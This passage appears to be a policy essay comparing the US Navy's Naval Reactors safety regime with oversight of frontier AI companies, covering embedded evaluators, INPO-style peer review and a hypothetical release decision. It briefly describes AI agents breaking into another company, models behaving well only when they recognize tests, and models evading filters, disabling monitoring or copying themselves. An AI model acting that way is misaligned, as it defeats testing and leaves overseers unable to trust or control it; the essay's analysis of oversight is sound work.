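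The internal teams promised in the White House accord partly meet this condition. They are supposed to get problems fixed, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord also provides for board oversight. But it isn't clear that the teams have the power to refuse a release.

The difficulty is protecting the engineer from dismissal. At Naval Reactors, the secretaries of energy and the Navy must both agree to shorten the director's term, but a chief executive can usually dismiss an employee without anyone else's consent. A law could require a government official to agree to the engineer's dismissal, which would copy one of the most useful features of Rickover's arrangement with little downside.

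This design would still leave several companies racing one another, and each would need a good director, whereas Naval Reactors needs only one at a time. If each of five companies independently had a one-in-ten chance in a given year of overruling a safety objection that turned out to be right, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them would do so that year.

### Reasons to keep the jobs apart

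Commercial rivalry is the most obvious reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slower pace, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Each new capability can help a company raise money, so a safety delay may cost it much more than lost sales. Hatz also describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model, safety research can raise total risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

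Amodei has asked for a separate regulator. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Chief executives rarely ask for a regulator that could stop their own products, though this one could also stop his competitors' products.

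The FAA is a mixed precedent. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Separating the two jobs by law therefore doesn't guarantee that the regulator will understand the product. An AI regulator that couldn't hire enough experts might end up relying on the companies in the same way.

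Moving AI development into the government wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because the government wants the technology too. When Amodei proposed a slower pace, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A regulator that answers to the president would be in an awkward position if it wanted to hold back the country's best model. Even the NRC, which Congress set up as an independent commission, is exposed to pressure from the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, who said he had been given no cause.

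Advanced AI could also threaten the government itself, which naval reactors could not. If Rickover had abused his position, he could have wrecked some ships and harmed many people, but he couldn't have used his reactors to take over the country. Harris and Harris fear that very advanced AI might let a small group, or even a political appointee with a four-year term, escape the usual checks on power. They want several people to approve major decisions and look to the chain of command for nuclear weapons as a starting point. If they are right, one person's final say, which defenders of Naval Reactors admire most, would be the most dangerous feature to copy.

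Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders would have trouble noticing a bad decision. Amodei has conceded that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A government project would probably publish less. Harris and Harris, who want overseers to talk directly and constantly with the researchers, report that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials learn.

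### Outsiders in the building

Embedded evaluators are meant to know what the builders know without sharing their incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders roughly the access that employees have. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared the team to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to the idea in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

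The first such team started in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk with them much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can publish its findings without approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can insist on redactions in a few categories defined in advance, but that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

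These terms are better in one way than those between Naval Reactors and the NRC. Unlike the NRC's reviewers, METR is there all the time and can disagree publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for evaluators, including having expertise and owning no Anthropic shares.

A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to the industry, and Anthropic could take back any authority it gave. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research center that also hosted some of them. The right to publish addresses part of this criticism, but no law requires Anthropic to keep hosting METR, and METR can't stop anything Anthropic does. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in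 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that federal legislation include embedded evaluators, which could supply the missing legal requirement.

#### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, prefers peer review. Writing in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, he said that Amodei's evaluators would lack the independence they need. He recommended a model based on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities created INPO in 1979, after Three Mile Island, because they realized that one company's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so he may be inclined to favor it.

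INPO sends teams to inspect each nuclear plant, usually about every two years. The teams include people who run other companies' plants and know where a tired crew is likely to take shortcuts. They report to the plant's chief executive and grade the plant from 1 to 5, and a poor grade can raise its insurance premium. INPO also accredits training programs and shares lessons from mishaps. It keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which encourages candor but means the public has to take the findings on trust.

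The first head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, was also a nuclear submarine officer. They brought the Navy's rigorous inspections, formal training and close attention to small faults to INPO. Because INPO neither builds reactors nor licenses them, this is probably the best evidence that other organizations can adopt naval methods without being both developer and regulator.

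But INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism had much more force once the NRC had shut the plant and it was losing money. INPO criticized the plant's management for years in the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

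AI companies have no regulator like that behind them. Victor acknowledges that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will step in, and it seems to him that the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly. The June directive against Anthropic's models showed that it can still intervene. But the threat of intervention encourages safe conduct only if companies know how to avoid it, and the government never explained publicly what Anthropic had to fix.

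Utilities also had less to lose by showing one another their work, because most sold electricity in separate regions. An AI engineer who inspected a competitor could learn how to beat it. Victor admits few companies will lend their best people or risk leaking their methods, and suggests hiring engineers who are worried about AI and paying them well. Companies that agree on a common pace may also face antitrust problems. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help.

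### Six conditions

Whichever arrangement they choose, AI companies would lack several things that made the director's job at Naval Reactors easier. In the table, a condition is "achievable" if a company or government could create it without a scientific breakthrough, even if the politics are unfavorable.

| Condition behind the naval record | In frontier AI | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
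| Known physics and tested margins | Absent | Better ways to predict how models behave |
| One customer | Absent | A state monopoly, which creates other dangers |
| Slow change | Achievable | Enforceable limits that cover every leading company |
| Experts who stay | Present in the companies, achievable outside | Much higher pay for reviewers |
| A clear definition of an accident | Achievable | An agreed list of events that always count |
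| Containment | Absent once a model gets out | Security that thieves and the model itself can't beat |

#### Known physics and tested margins

Naval engineers can calculate how a core will respond before they build it, and the same physics applies in an emergency as in a test. AI developers have no comparable theory. They train a model on examples and rewards, then run tests to find out what it has learned to do. This process can produce behavior the developer didn't intend, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company.

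Unlike a reactor, an AI model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing finished models. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share r of N tests. A perfect result then rules out only failure rates above about 3/((1 − r)N), by the same reasoning that weakens a safety record kept in secret. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3 percent if the model recognized none of the tests and 3 percent if it recognized 90 percent of them, but the developer may not know how many it recognized.

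AI researchers can reply that they can make a model fail thousands of times in tests, which nobody could afford to do with reactors, and can partly examine what happens inside it. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Rickover's engineers also had little experience in 1950, and they learned from prototypes. But they started with well-understood physics, and their prototypes couldn't deliberately behave well during tests, as an AI model might.

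#### One customer

Naval Reactors has one customer and no competitors. Frontier developers sell to millions of people and compete for nearly all of them, so a customer who dislikes one company's precautions can switch to another the same day.

Amodei's best reply is that competition can also reward safety. He calls this a race to the top and says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies then took more interest in it. He is probably partly right, since Altman matched the promise of embedded evaluators almost at once. But access for six evaluators costs a company little, and cases of a rival matching an expensive delay are harder to find.

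Having a single customer isn't enough to ensure safety, as the Soviet Navy's accidents showed. A government that bought every frontier model could insist on high safety standards, or it could push to deploy models despite safety concerns.

#### Slow change

Up to 2003, Naval Reactors developed a new plant design about every two years, and it ran many of the plants for decades. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took four years to go from barely managing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

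A good safety record would be weak evidence that a frontier AI company's next model is safe. If a company released 20 equally dangerous models without a catastrophe, the record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about one in seven per release. In practice, each model would probably be more capable than the last, so the early successes would be little guide to the risk from the newest one.

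The table calls this condition achievable because companies could choose to go more slowly. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He had earlier argued that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time," as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The limits look unlikely soon because the president opposes even slowing down and American law would not bind China.

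#### Experts who stay

Naval Reactors keeps its best engineers, many of them for a whole career. Frontier companies also have plenty of talent and can afford to keep it, but a government regulator would struggle to match their pay. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, equal to 400 years of pay at $250,000, a high federal salary.

Victor thinks enough top engineers care about safety to staff a good peer-review body if the pay keeps them interested. Paying a few hundred people well would be a small expense for the AI industry. So far METR has had six people at Anthropic, while Naval Reactors had about 240 in its field offices alone in 2003. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier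 lab, and he calls the arrangement a pilot.

He seems right about the scale. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the July attack. Six people spending one minute on each would need almost five weeks of full-time work to read them all. In practice they would have to read a sample or let another AI model do much of the reading, in which case they would need to know whether that model was reliable.

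#### A clear definition of an accident

A damaged reactor core counts as an accident even if nobody gets hurt, which makes the naval claim easier to check. AI has no agreed equivalent. California's transparency law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its consequences, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack was far from a catastrophe by that standard. Amodei notes that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he treats it as a warning for the whole industry.

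If the AI industry counted only catastrophes as accidents, it could report a perfect record until the first one happened. A definition closer to the naval one would count any event in which a model broke out of its limits, whatever the damage. For example, a model might enter an outside system without permission, disable its monitoring or copy itself to another computer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had accidents of the first kind.

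Some cases would still be borderline, such as an agent that got around an internet filter to ask an outside chatbot a question. It broke a limit, but few people would compare that to a melted core. Naval Reactors grades its events to handle such cases, and AI companies could do the same. Someone outside the company would have to assign the grades, because companies under the accord don't share a government-appointed auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

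#### Containment

A submarine's hull and the cold water around it hold back much of what a damaged core releases, and the accident is confined to that ship. An AI model, however, is a very large file, and whoever copies it has the whole model. Researchers at the companies told Harris and Harris that foreign governments were regularly stealing leading models. These claims are anonymous, and security has improved somewhat since, but a company might not know that its model had been copied.

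If a flaw turns up in a model that runs only on an AI company's own computers, the company can repair or switch off every copy within hours, as Anthropic did when it disabled two models for all its customers in June. The Navy would have to bring its submarines home one at a time. The company's advantage helps with ordinary flaws, but not with stolen copies or models that a developer has published for anyone to download, and it comes too late if agents have already spread to other people's machines.

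### A release decision under concurrence

Suppose an AI company adopted the naval procedure unchanged. A manager wants to release a new model that works on long tasks by itself, and writes the release order as a finished letter. The sections for cyberattacks, biology, security, monitoring and model behavior must all sign it. The embedded evaluators get a copy, and so does the chief executive, as the director does at Naval Reactors.

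In early tests the model went beyond its permitted limits in 6 of 2,000 tasks, or 0.3 percent. Engineers gave it extra training, and it stayed within them in all of the next 2,000 tasks. The manager presents this as a success. By the rule of three, the failure rate should now be below 0.15 percent, at most half the earlier rate.

An engineer in the model behavior section reads the records and finds that the model wrote in 800 of the new tasks that it might be in a test. If she excludes those, 1,200 tasks are left, and the bound rises to 0.25 percent. So the extra training may have fixed the problem, or it may have changed little except how the model behaves when it suspects a test. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, a rate of 0.25 percent would mean 2,500 violations daily. She refuses to sign and asks for six weeks to build tests that the model can't recognize.

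The manager replies that most of the violations were trivial and that a rival will release a similar model in three weeks. They can't agree, and neither can their section heads, so she writes a dissent. So far, the procedure has worked well. The person who understood the problem had the power to hold up the letter, and her reasons reached the chief executive.

The chief executive then has to decide. If the company expected the model to bring in $20 million a day, a six-week delay would cost it $840 million, and the rival might keep some of the customers permanently. The director of Naval Reactors would face angry admirals over a delay but would not lose the Navy's business, because the Navy would have no other reactor to buy. The chief executive could compromise by releasing the model without access to the internet or other tools, much as Naval Reactors restricted how crews used a faulty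 circuit until a permanent repair was ready.

If he released the model over her objection, few people could stop him. His board could, and at OpenAI the safety committee could do so alone. The Commerce Department might be able to restrict foreign access if it learned of the problem and wanted to act. The evaluators would have no power to hold the release, but they could publish their disagreement, which might embarrass him into waiting. The engineer would have no further appeal inside the company.

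If he decided to wait, his board could replace him with someone who wouldn't. A large customer such as the Pentagon could also press for earlier access. Neither he, the board nor the customer could make the rival wait, so the public might face much the same danger three weeks later from another company's model.

The letter also comes late, because the company's own staff and agents would probably have been using the model for weeks before anyone drafted it. The director of Naval Reactors personally authorizes a new reactor's first chain reaction, long before the ship joins the fleet. The closest equivalent in AI is the first time a new model runs with access to tools, and a company that followed the naval procedure would require all the signatures then.
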